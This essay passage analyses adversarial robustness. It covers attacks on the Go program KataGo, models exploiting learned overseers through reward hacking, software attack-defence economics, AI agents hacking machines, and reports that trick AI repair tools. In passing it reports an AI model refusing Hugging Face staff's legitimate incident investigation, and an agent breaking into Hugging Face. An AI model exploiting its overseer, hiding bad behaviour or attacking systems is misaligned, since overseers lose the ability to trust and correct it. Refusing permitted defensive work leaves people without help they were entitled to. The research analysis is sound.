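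The 14% is therefore the compute needed to find the flaw, and exploiting it afterwards takes almost none. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People have beaten both using the same strategy.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computation as before, and it won 47% of its games against the defended program when that program examined 4,096 positions per move.

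Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. They wanted a program that avoids blunders a person would not make and takes a lot of computing power to beat, but they did not expect it to play perfectly.

By then, KataGo's developers had added more positions, but further training raised the original adversary's win rate from zero to 92%, with 8% of the computation used for the defence. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that needs no ring. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training this adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

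The researchers' own first defence was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary. But the ninth adversary, trained with 26% as much computation as the final KataGo, won 90% of its games against it. Another adversary, trained outside the arms race with less than 5% as much computation as the final KataGo, won 81%.

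Finally, Tseng and colleagues tried a different type of network. KataGo's was convolutional, so it combined information from neighbouring points and passed it outwards step by step. David Wu, KataGo's creator, had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it played as well as the best people at high search settings, but it too lost to a ring attack.

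More search usually helped the defended program, as the table shows. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, where several of the researchers worked.

| Defence | Attack | Positions the defended program searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
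| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. None of the new adversaries matched the original's 97% win rate when the program searched 4,096 positions or more, and one attack almost stopped working at that level of search. But all three defended programs still lost in ways a person could easily avoid.

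### Why each repair left room for another attack

Defending against a known attack that had stopped changing took much less computation than developing the attack. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

But an attacker needs only one reachable position that the defender still misjudges. Suppose that finding a new variant of the attack takes 18 units of effort, training against it takes one, and each repair stops only one variant. A defender who waits for attackers to reveal their variants uses one unit for every 18 the attackers use, but a defender who wants to be safe beforehand must also find the variants, which brings the total to 19 units each. For 100 variants, the defender needs 1,900 units, while an attacker still needs only 18 to find one that the defender missed.

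There may be far more than 100 variants. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu pointed out that most of the new attacks still relied on rings and that which variant an adversary finds is somewhat arbitrary. Rings differ in size, how firmly their stones connect, whether the group inside can survive, and many other ways. Eight such features with three possibilities each would give 6,561 combinations. A person who understands the trick can handle them all in much the same way, but training KataGo against some of them did not reliably protect it against the rest.

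Wu attributes the losses to the way KataGo learned to count the empty points next to a group, which works when the stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. For example, a method that passes a running count from stone to stone might go round a ring and count the same points twice. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Go has been un-solved* doubted that this fully explained the losses, because KataGo solves simpler problems involving enclosed empty points. Wu replied that KataGo solves them when there is no large loop and fails when there is one, which is evidence that the loop causes the failures.

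Self-play could leave such an error in place for a long time. If a flaw decides only one ordinary game in a million, repairing it would add at most one win per million games, so training would hardly correct it. But an opponent who can steer the game towards the flaw can use it every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against an equally strong copy that thinks the same way discourages exploration. In Christiano and colleagues' game with backdoors, a rare flaw was easier to defend against because the trigger was chosen at random, whereas in Go the attacker chooses it.

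### What has changed since 2024

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, from 2025, describes a network that alternates transformer layers with layers of the older type. This design reduced the probability of a successful attack by the existing ring adversary from 70% to 24%. However, earlier defences also did well against existing adversaries before failing against new ones.

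KataGo has also changed. Its *Extra Networks* page mentions continuing work on blind spots through 2025, and the project released new transformer networks in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a Go analysis service, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. But nobody seems to have published a test that trains a new adversary against these networks, so it is unclear how exploitable they are. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested failed, but it was a much weaker program, so that result doesn't show whether the new networks would fail too. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* describes circular groups as still difficult for Go programs.

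Both Go teams suggested replacing simple self-play with methods that train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several such methods in another two-player game. Some made players harder to exploit than a player trained without an opponent that learns. But a newly trained exploiter eventually beat the players produced by every method, so none had come close to an equilibrium.

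Language models can also gain a lot from this kind of training without becoming immune. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), one model learned to write prompts that draw out harmful answers while another learned to resist them. The success rates of three established attacks, each adapted to the model under test, fell from 45%–62% before this training to 7%–25% afterwards.

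### Training an AI against a learned overseer

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that the same weakness threatens many plans for making AI safe, because they use helper models to train or check a main model. For example, developers may train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, and then train the main model to earn high predicted ratings. Because this training searches for answers that the reward model rates highly, it can teach the main model to exploit any error in the reward model, which is called reward hacking.

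FAR.AI rates the risk as high for learned reward models and for debate, and as low to medium for auditing tools, because a model usually earns no reward for fooling an auditor. That advantage weakens if developers keep retraining a model until it passes the audit. In 2023, FAR.AI subjectively estimated a 20% chance that researchers make AI systems robust before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they do so only afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never do. "Robust" here means only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe.

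In an online discussion of the essay, one reader replied that the overseer doesn't need to be robust, because developers want the main model and need the overseer only to steer that model's final behaviour well. The overseer therefore only has to be accurate about what the main model currently does. If the main model begins to exploit an error, people see the results, rate them badly and retrain the overseer. On this view, a fragile overseer means that training needs more human ratings, but it doesn't make training fail.

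One of the essay's writers accepted much of this but thought the extra work could be enormous. If an overseer learned the general idea behind the ring attack, a few corrections might be enough, but if each correction fixed only one variant, 6,561 variants would need 6,561 corrections. Exploitation might also outpace the ratings. If training rewards bad behaviour for a while, later corrections might teach the model to hide that behaviour instead of removing it.

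The Go results give each side some support. The reader who defended the overseer relied on known attacks being easy to repair, which they were in Go. Developers can also stop using an overseer after training, whereas KataGo has to face new opponents for as long as people use it. But everyone can see when a Go program has lost. When a model fools an overseer, the recorded score goes up, and the failure is discovered only if a person recognises that the work is bad. The overseer's defender accepted that people themselves must be hard to fool, but this is hardest to ensure when people can't easily check the work, which is when developers most need an AI overseer.

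FAR.AI prefers to design training so that it can tolerate a vulnerable helper, such as an overseer. One proposal is to return the main model to an earlier version whenever people correct the overseer, and then train it again. The main model would then lose whatever it had learned from exploiting the overseer, and the overseer would only have to avoid falling for the same trick twice. This kind of repair was easy in Go, but repeating the training takes extra compute, and people still have to notice the trick the first time.

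## Attack and defence in software security

Training KataGo against one ring attack left it vulnerable to others. A software defender can have an easier task, because a correct repair removes a flaw permanently, and a program that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws. A defender who keeps finding and repairing them could eventually remove them all.

The offence-defence balance is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with how much defenders must spend to stop them. A common saying is that an attacker needs only one hole while a defender has to close them all, which implies that the balance always favours attackers.

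People also use the term for other things, such as how much damage attacks do or how tempting it is to attack first. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that asking which side the balance favours is useful, since the aim is to move it towards defence either way. That is reasonable advice for governments, but anyone who relies on defenders to win still needs to know how likely they are to do so.

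### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides invest more. Some earlier definitions treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so if $3 million spent on attack could overcome $1 million spent on defence, then $6 million should overcome $2 million.

The software model concerns zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If the two sides search independently, the defender also finds, on average, a share D/N of the attacker's flaws and can repair them, which leaves the attacker with an average of A × (1 − D/N) zero days.

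Suppose a program has 20 flaws and an attacker wants to find, on average, one zero day, meaning a flaw the defender hasn't found. If the defender finds two flaws, the attacker has to find about 1.1. If the defender finds 10, the attacker has to find only two, which is a fifth of the defender's effort. But if the defender finds 18, the attacker has to find 10, and if the defender finds 19, the attacker has to find all 20. As the defender finds more flaws, the attacker's effort relative to the defender's first falls and then rises.

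The same pattern appears when the two sides are equally good at searching. Suppose each side finds each of the 20 flaws with probability p, and an attack works if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. The probability that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p), so the attack works with probability 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^20. This is 85% when p is 0.1, 99.7% when p is 0.5, 85% when p is 0.9, and 18% when p is 0.99.

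When the attacker and defender each find only a few of a program's flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once both can find nearly all of them, the defender has already repaired almost everything the attacker finds.

**The attacker needs only one hole, as the saying goes, but does not always win.** In this example, the attacker fails 82% of the time when p is 0.99. However, the defender has to be extremely thorough to benefit, since the attacker is as likely to succeed when both sides find 90% of the flaws as when both find 10%.

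In the earlier game, where the defender had 100 points to hold, the chance of success depended only on the ratio of the two budgets, so doubling both didn't change it. In software, each repair lasts, so the defender doesn't have to keep dividing a budget among the same points.

Some attacks also need more than one flaw. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero days in Windows. If an attack on the 20-flaw program needs any four flaws that the defender missed, its chance of success when p is 0.9 falls from 85% to about 10%. The defender can stop such an attack by preventing one of the several things the attacker has to get right.

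### What the scaling result depends on

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, fully covering a weak point stops attacks there. Second, with enough investment, the defender can cover every weak point. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap. Fourth, the whole attack fails if it fails at every point, but has a real chance if it succeeds at one.

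Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits 80% of the time. Two missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. More spending by both sides only increases the damage, because interceptors get in one another's way if the ship fires too many.

The value of searching for software flaws depends heavily on whether attackers and defenders find the same ones. The security researcher Eric Rescorla has argued that attackers seldom rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, so searching for flaws does little to protect anyone. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this argument consistent with their model at low levels of investment, and say that the best study of rediscovery supports it but does not settle the question.

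AI could change this if attackers and defenders use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws. When p is 0.5 and the searches are independent, the defender finds only half of the flaws the attacker finds. If the defender instead found 90% of them, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 99.7% to 64%, even though neither side found more flaws in total.

The model also leaves out newly added flaws. Suppose both sides have found each of the 20 old flaws with chance 0.99, and an update then adds five new ones, each of which they find with chance 0.5. The attacker's chance of success rises from 18% to 81%. Defenders therefore have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. Murphy and Stone (2025) report in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that Lohn expects AI to help design safer systems but also to produce more, and more complicated, software that needs defending.

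Removing unneeded code helps however thorough the search is. When p is 0.9, reducing the number of flaws from 20 to 10 would lower the attacker's chance from 85% to 61%. Linux developers have recently been deleting unmaintained code for this purpose.

### When repairs arrive late

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone writes a fix and they install it. The table adds this delay to the 20-flaw example. Its last two columns assume a 10% and a 50% chance, respectively, that each flaw the defender has found is still open when the attack comes.

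| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's success with no delay | With 10% of known flaws still open | With 50% still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 85% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 18% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 88% | over 99.9% |

Delay in installing repairs hardly matters when both sides find few flaws, because the defender has few repairs to install. But it removes nearly all the benefit defenders were supposed to get from searching harder. With a tenth of the known flaws still open, the attacker succeeds 88% of the time even against a defender who has found every flaw. To reduce that to 18%, the defender must close 99 of every 100 flaws in time.

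These columns are calculated with independent delays, so at least one flaw is nearly always unrepaired. An organisation is much safer if it is fully up to date most of the time than if it is always slightly behind. If it installs all its repairs together and is out of date a tenth of the time, the attacker's chance is only 26% when p is 0.99.

Many businesses lack basic security measures. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The survey also found that 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

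Murphy and Stone call such firms "trailing-edge organizations" and argue that the scaling result doesn't apply to them, because it assumes that defenders invest more as attackers do. These firms tend to increase spending only after a successful attack. Until now, this may have been a sensible gamble, since skilled attackers have been scarce and most firms haven't been worth their time.

Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5% chance of earning $10,000, so it is worth $500 on average. If the attack takes $1,000 of a skilled person's time, nobody will bother. If AI reduces the cost to $50, the attack becomes profitable even though the firm's defences haven't changed. The firm had relied on the attacker's costs, which it doesn't control.

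AI may also leave less time for repairs. Murphy and Stone cite research which found that experts took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. At that pace, a firm that installs updates within two weeks would often have been safe. If AI cuts the time to a few days, the same policy will be too slow. A published repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

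### AI agents attacking and defending the same machines

Contests between AI agents can show how attack and defence compare when nobody has to wait for a repair. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a website for practising hacking legally. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. One agent on each team defended the team's machine while another attacked the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

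| What counts as success | Share of the 46 teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defence: repairing at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defence: repairing a flaw and keeping every service running | 23.9% |
| Defence: doing both and keeping the opponent out | 15.2% |

On the most generous measure, defenders did much better than attackers, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But repairing one flaw doesn't make a machine safe if it has others, and a repair is of little use if it shuts down the service it was meant to protect. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings that had nothing wrong with them. Zhang describes a related problem in AI models, where a defence against one kind of attack can weaken protection against another.

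On the two stricter measures, the defenders lost their lead and succeeded slightly less often than the attackers. Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on either measure and describe the result as near parity. But with so few matches, they could have missed a large difference. On the strictest measure, the 95% interval runs from a 3.6-point lead for defenders to a 29.7-point lead for attackers.

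The strictest measure may also understate how well defenders did. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven teams satisfied the measure, because it also required a repair and uninterrupted service. It is unclear how many of the rest of the 33 a defender had protected and how many the attacker failed to break into for other reasons.

Thirteen teams broke into the opponent's machine, six of them captured the first of two hidden files that scored points, and one gained full control and captured the second. An attack that needs several steps is itself a conjunctive task, although more attackers might have finished in a longer match.

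The defenders had full access to their machines from the start, while the attackers began with only an address. People had to step in to help agents on both sides. Alias Robotics, where some of the researchers work, makes the software that ran the agents and would benefit if more defenders adopted it. The contest is good evidence that AI doesn't automatically favour attackers, but weak evidence about companies that take weeks to install a patch. Balassone and colleagues suggest adding such delays to future contests.

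### Finding and fixing flaws in bulk

Since those matches, AI models have become much better at finding flaws in real software. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) collects some of the evidence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. The Firefox 150 release alone included 271 fixes for flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced that month.

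Mozilla's figures are especially useful because they count repairs. Anthropic said that the same model had found thousands of zero days in major operating systems and browsers, but a count of discoveries doesn't show how many have been fixed. In March and April 2026, the public catalogue of known software flaws grew faster than in any earlier month since it began in 1999. A flaw in the catalogue may not have a repair yet, or users may not have installed the repair.

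Even a count of repairs doesn't show how safe a program has become, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. A twentyfold increase in Firefox's monthly fixes could mean that its defenders went from finding a tenth of its flaws to finding half, or that they now find 99%. If attackers improved as much, the 20-flaw example suggests that they would be better off in the first case and much worse off in the second.

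Defenders gain more clearly if they get the better tools first. In the 20-flaw example, if defenders have a 0.9 chance of finding each flaw and attackers still have a 0.1 chance, attacks succeed 18% of the time, compared with 85% when both sides have the same tools. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could have given defenders such a lead. But Happe and colleagues report that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which has comparable abilities, in the same month, so any lead was probably short.

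Restrictions can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use one of Anthropic's models to investigate, but the model refused because of its safeguards against hacking. They used a model with openly available weights instead.

A developer can gain the most by finding a flaw before releasing the software, since users then have no patch to install. Murphy and Stone describe a case in which Google used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite that human reviewers had missed. The developers fixed it before releasing the affected version, which avoided the delay in installing patches that weakens most defences.

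Criminals and groups linked to governments are also using AI tools in their operations, according to AI companies' analyses cited in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Happe and colleagues found that, in the companies' reports, these groups mostly used AI to work faster and rarely to create new kinds of attack. But they also describe a case from July 2026 as the first documented ransomware attack that an AI model carried out entirely by itself. (Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays.) They expect AI to favour attackers in the short term and perhaps defenders later, the same order as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

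### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, tested how quickly defenders can act. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the maintainers didn't fix them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif, working partly with AI, showed that an attacker could use two flaws to take over web servers.

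Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, attributes the delay in fixing the bug to long-neglected maintenance. In terms of the 20-flaw example, the defenders had found the flaw but left it open because they underestimated it. AI can therefore help attackers by making an old, apparently harmless flaw usable, even if it finds no new ones. A long backlog of minor bugs becomes more dangerous each time the tools improve.

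Calif told the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, and the two spent months secretly getting repairs to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on 21 October. The secrecy mostly held, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempted attacks came four days earlier, on 17 October. Whittaker thinks some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Independent discovery would be a case of the overlap that Rescorla considered rare, though here the defenders had found the flaws first and were still distributing the repairs.

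Many organisations found the patch hard to apply even after it was released. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked. PHP also runs inside routers, storage devices and office equipment whose owners may never have heard of it.

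Attempts to exploit the flaws increased sharply soon after the public release, but the expected wave of break-ins didn't follow. At the end of October, Whittaker wrote that defenders had largely averted it. In a Substack note from the same period, Sanabria reported successful attacks on decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract attackers, but knew of no real breaches. The published attack code didn't seem to work. Ferreira's headline of 4 November describes the attack as ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with these accounts unless the situation changed within a few days.

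By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The low number of break-ins can't settle that alone, because it could follow from either a successful defence or a false alarm. It has at least two explanations. The largest hosts received fixes early, which protected many sites at once, and the flaws were very hard to exploit, which gave everyone else more time. Sanabria and Whittaker both thought luck was partly responsible. Whittaker warned that much of the internet was still vulnerable, and Sanabria thought it was probably only a matter of time before someone else built a working attack.

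The emergency therefore partly supports both sides of the argument. A few large companies can quickly protect a great many users if warned privately, which is an advantage for defenders. But the scaling result holds only if nearly every flaw is closed, and PHP is installed in so many places that this will probably take years. Whittaker adds that the foundation is short of money and receives more and more bug reports, while its number of contributors stays about the same.

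### Reports that take seconds to write and hours to check

A software project can receive more bug reports without learning of more flaws. Many projects run bug bounties, which pay people who find a flaw and report it privately. Bounties let strangers help improve the software, as long as their reports are true. But an AI model can write a plausible report about a nonexistent flaw in seconds, and Happe and colleagues say that an expert may need hours or even days to check one. As with distractions in a debate, it takes less effort to confuse the judge, in this case the expert, than to inform them.

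The best-known case of a rise in invalid security reports is the cURL project, whose free software transfers data on billions of devices. Historically, about 15% of the security reports it received were valid. In 2025, this fell to 5%, while the number of reports reached a record. If each report takes two hours to check, the time maintainers spent for each real flaw rose from about 13 hours to 40.

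The maintainers tried stricter submission forms, software meant to detect AI-written text, and judging reporters by their reputation. None of these worked well enough, and in early 2026 they stopped paying for reports. In contest terms, this removed the prize for sending in anything that might pass as a flaw.

People can still report flaws to cURL, though it no longer pays them, and Happe and colleagues found no sign that ending the bounty has reduced the number of reports. The reports have also become much better, and the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, now says he spends several hours a day on good ones. AI models were getting better at finding real flaws at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty. The maintainers have also started to use AI tools.

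The improvement solved the problem of false reports, which waste the time of the people who check them. But it also made it more obvious that true reports take time, because someone has to write and test each repair. A project with the same few maintainers can still fall behind when every report is right. In the 20-flaw example, p then rises while more of the known flaws stay open, which can leave attackers better off.

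Checking a report takes less work if maintainers ask for a test that demonstrates the flaw. Someone who has found a real flaw can often supply one, and a maintainer can run it in minutes. Checking is harder in an audit for hidden flaws in an AI model, where people often disagree about whether strange behaviour is a flaw at all. Requiring a test would still exclude some true reports, since PHP had real flaws that nobody could demonstrate for two years.

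### Whether attack costs a thousandth of defence

Happe and colleagues also repeat an estimate that attacking a project through malicious patches or bug fixes costs about a thousandth as much as defending it. The figure comes from *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2025), which studied a narrower kind of attack. The attacker submits a bug report, rather than a patch, to a project that uses AI to repair bugs automatically, and tries to trick the AI into writing a harmful patch.

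Przymus and colleagues used a small open model to write 51 such reports for copies of five well-known software projects. Some reports were meant to waste time, and others to make the software less secure, for example by getting the AI to undo an earlier security fix. The repair tool produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted. For 35 of the 51 patches, the project's own automated tests showed no new failures.

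| Step | Average cost per report |
|---|---|
| Writing a malicious report | $0.0003 |
| Screening a report with the best single AI filter | $0.0027 |
| Running the repair tool | $0.87 |

The estimate comes from the repair tool, which costs nearly 3,000 times as much to run as the report costs to write. But the defensive step is screening, which costs about nine times as much as the attack. Running the tool doesn't count as defence, because a project pays the same $0.87 to repair a genuine bug, and the money is wasted only when the report is malicious.

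A ratio of nine to one still favours the attacker, but the defender can afford it. Screening 1,000 reports costs $2.70. If 10 of them are malicious, the best filter in the study, which caught 47% of malicious reports, would stop about five and save about $4 in wasted repairs. The filter would pay for itself if more than about one report in 150 were malicious, ignoring any genuine reports it blocked by mistake.

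The more serious problem is that screening misses many attacks. Even when Przymus and colleagues combined all their filters with an AI review of the finished patches, they caught only 37 of the 51 attacks. Catching some of those 37 depended on a person reading the AI's comments and recognising the danger. Using every filter together also raised more false alarms, which take time to check.

Two experts who examined the malicious reports found them plausible at first, but thought people could stop most of them by looking more closely. The study's cost figures exclude this work. If a developer who earns $60 an hour spends 10 minutes checking a patch, the check costs $10, more than 30,000 times as much as the report. If a project needs people to review every patch, a thousandth may therefore understate the defender's disadvantage.

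Comparing costs for a single report can also mislead, because the attacker's cost depends on the project's rules. A project can let the repair tool act only on reports from contributors it trusts, as Przymus and colleagues suggest. An attacker would then have to earn that trust, which costs far more than a fraction of a cent. The project would still have to spend time on everyone else's reports, because some will describe real flaws that an attacker could also find.

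## Manipulation of prediction markets

A trader who corrects a false price in a prediction market profits at the expense of whoever distorted it, while a maintainer who checks a false bug report spends time and earns nothing. Many economists have therefore expected prediction markets to resist manipulation.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a candidate wins an election, and it sells for 60 cents. A trader who thinks the candidate has a 70% chance expects to make 10 cents by buying it, while one who thinks the chance is 50% expects to make 10 cents by selling it. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so the price settles where the two sides' bets balance, and people read 60 cents as a 60% chance. Traders with more money have more influence on the price, whether or not they know more.

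Some people would pay to make a prediction market's estimate wrong. For example, a candidate who is behind may want to look strong to donors. In 2003, the US government cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, a planned market on political events, after critics objected, among other things, that terrorists could use it to mislead the authorities.

### What a false price costs

In some markets, traders deal with an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a widely used design. A trader who moves the probability from p to q receives b × ln(q/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. The operator chooses b, the liquidity, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. Barnes and Christiano used the same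 logarithmic formula to stop debaters from exaggerating.

Suppose an event's true chance is 50%, the market price starts there, and a manipulator pushes it to 80%. The manipulator gains b × ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47b, if the event happens and loses 0.92b if it doesn't, which averages to a loss of about 0.22b. A second trader who pushes the price back to 50% has the opposite payoffs, and so gains about 0.22b on average. If b is $1,000, the manipulator's expected loss and the second trader's expected gain are both $223.

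The manipulator can push the price again, but each push costs another $223 and gives someone else the chance to earn $223. The operator doesn't pay for this exchange, because the market maker's total loss depends only on the first and last prices. If the market opens at 50%, the operator can lose at most b × ln 2, or $693.

| Manipulator pushes a true 50% to | Expected loss, and expected gain from correcting it | With b at $1,000 |
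|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005b | $5 |
| 60% | 0.020b | $20 |
| 80% | 0.223b | $223 |
| 95% | 0.830b | $830 |
| 99% | 1.614b | $1,614 |

Small distortions are cheap for the manipulator and hardly worth correcting. Doubling a small push roughly quadruples both figures.

The calculation also assumes that the second trader knows the true chance. In practice, a sudden jump to 80% could come from a manipulator or from an insider with real information. If the two are equally likely, and the true chance is 50% in the first case and 80% in the second, the best estimate is 65%. A sensible trader would undo only half of the jump.

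### Why a manipulator might make prices better

Hanson argues in the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* that manipulators usually improve a market. He was replying to a writer who feared that coal and oil companies would corrupt a market on climate change. Hanson compares manipulators to noise traders, people who trade for reasons unrelated to a contract's value. Noise traders lose money on average, which attracts informed traders who hope to win that money.

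For example, suppose the true chance is 50%, the price is 55%, and researching the true chance costs 0.1b. Correcting the price would earn only 0.005b, so nobody does the research and the price stays wrong. If a manipulator pushes the price to 80%, correcting it earns 0.22b. Someone who suspects manipulation now has a reason to do the research, and the price ends up at 50%, which is more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

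*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which a manipulator wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. The average target doesn't affect prices, because the other traders allow for it. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the profits of informed traders.

This claim is about averages over many possible manipulators. Hanson accepts that any particular purchase raises the price if other traders think the buyer may know something, and that the theory may not hold in cases its assumptions don't cover. One reader of the post asked how traders would tell an insider from a manipulator. If they always reverse the price change from an unexplained trade, the price won't reflect what an insider knows.

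The first laboratory tests supported Hanson. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, in which people traded a contract that could pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders learned one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the rest learned the second, so together they knew what it would pay. Some traders also received a bonus that grew with the typical price. The others knew that these traders wanted a higher price and allowed for it, and prices stayed as accurate as before.

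In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who could see the prices and had to guess what the contract was worth. The manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a target value, which the experimenters had set without regard to the contract's true value. The manipulators tried to move prices but did not make the observers' guesses less accurate.

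Records of real markets seemed to show the same pattern. In a history of attempts to manipulate political betting markets, Rhode and Strumpf found that prices almost always moved at first and then quickly returned close to where they had been.

### A manipulator who knew the answer

Deck and colleagues noticed that the manipulators in these experiments had to bear their own trading losses. A terrorist hiding a target, or a company protecting a billion-dollar contract, might not care about them. When several manipulators shared a goal, each could also leave the expensive trading to the others. The team therefore designed a market that favoured the manipulator.

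Eight traders bought and sold a contract that was worth 100 if an event called Black occurred and 0 if it didn't. Each trader received a private hint that was right two thirds of the time. If six of the eight hints pointed to Black, the chance of Black rose to 94%. A good market would combine the hints in its price. Separate forecasters watched the trading and earned more the better they predicted the event.

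In most rounds of one session, the team added a manipulator who knew what would happen, held a third of the cash, and earned money only when forecasters were wrong. Without manipulators, the average price in each round correlated at 0.69 with the best estimate from all the hints, or 0.59 when traders had extra cash. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Experienced forecasters did no better than guessing, and beginners tended to predict the wrong event.

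Hanson's argument fails here because it treats manipulators as noise traders, whereas these manipulators knew the truth and always wanted forecasters to believe the opposite. The other traders couldn't predict the direction of the attack, and nobody could do more research or bring in more money once it began. Correcting the price would have been profitable, but no single trader knew enough to do it.

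The manipulators made money from trading in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active, though nobody paid them to do so, while the ordinary traders lost 9% on average. This is probably because someone who knows the outcome can profit from other people's mistaken offers. A manipulator with inside knowledge may therefore avoid the losses that are supposed to deter manipulation.

The market still contained useful information outside the prices. Manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but made only 22% of the offers, so the balance of buy and sell offers reflected what the ordinary traders knew. The forecasters who earned the most relied on that balance. A manipulator who expected forecasters to do this could presumably distort the offers too.

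Each kind of session was run only once, so all the results with manipulators come from a single group of traders. Those results show that a prediction market can fail completely, but not how often this would happen.

### Holding a price in place on election day

Something similar may have happened in a large public market. In *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) studied every trade on the 2012 US presidential election at Intrade, a betting exchange based in Ireland. The data cover about 6,300 anonymous accounts.

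One account bet on Mitt Romney or against Barack Obama for months. In the last two weeks it supplied a third of all the money bet on Romney, and it eventually lost almost $7 million. On the afternoon of election day, the market had offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at just above 70% and to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at just below 30%. Most of these offers were later accepted, and the records show that those came from the same account. Such large offers are risky while news is arriving, because better-informed people can trade against them.

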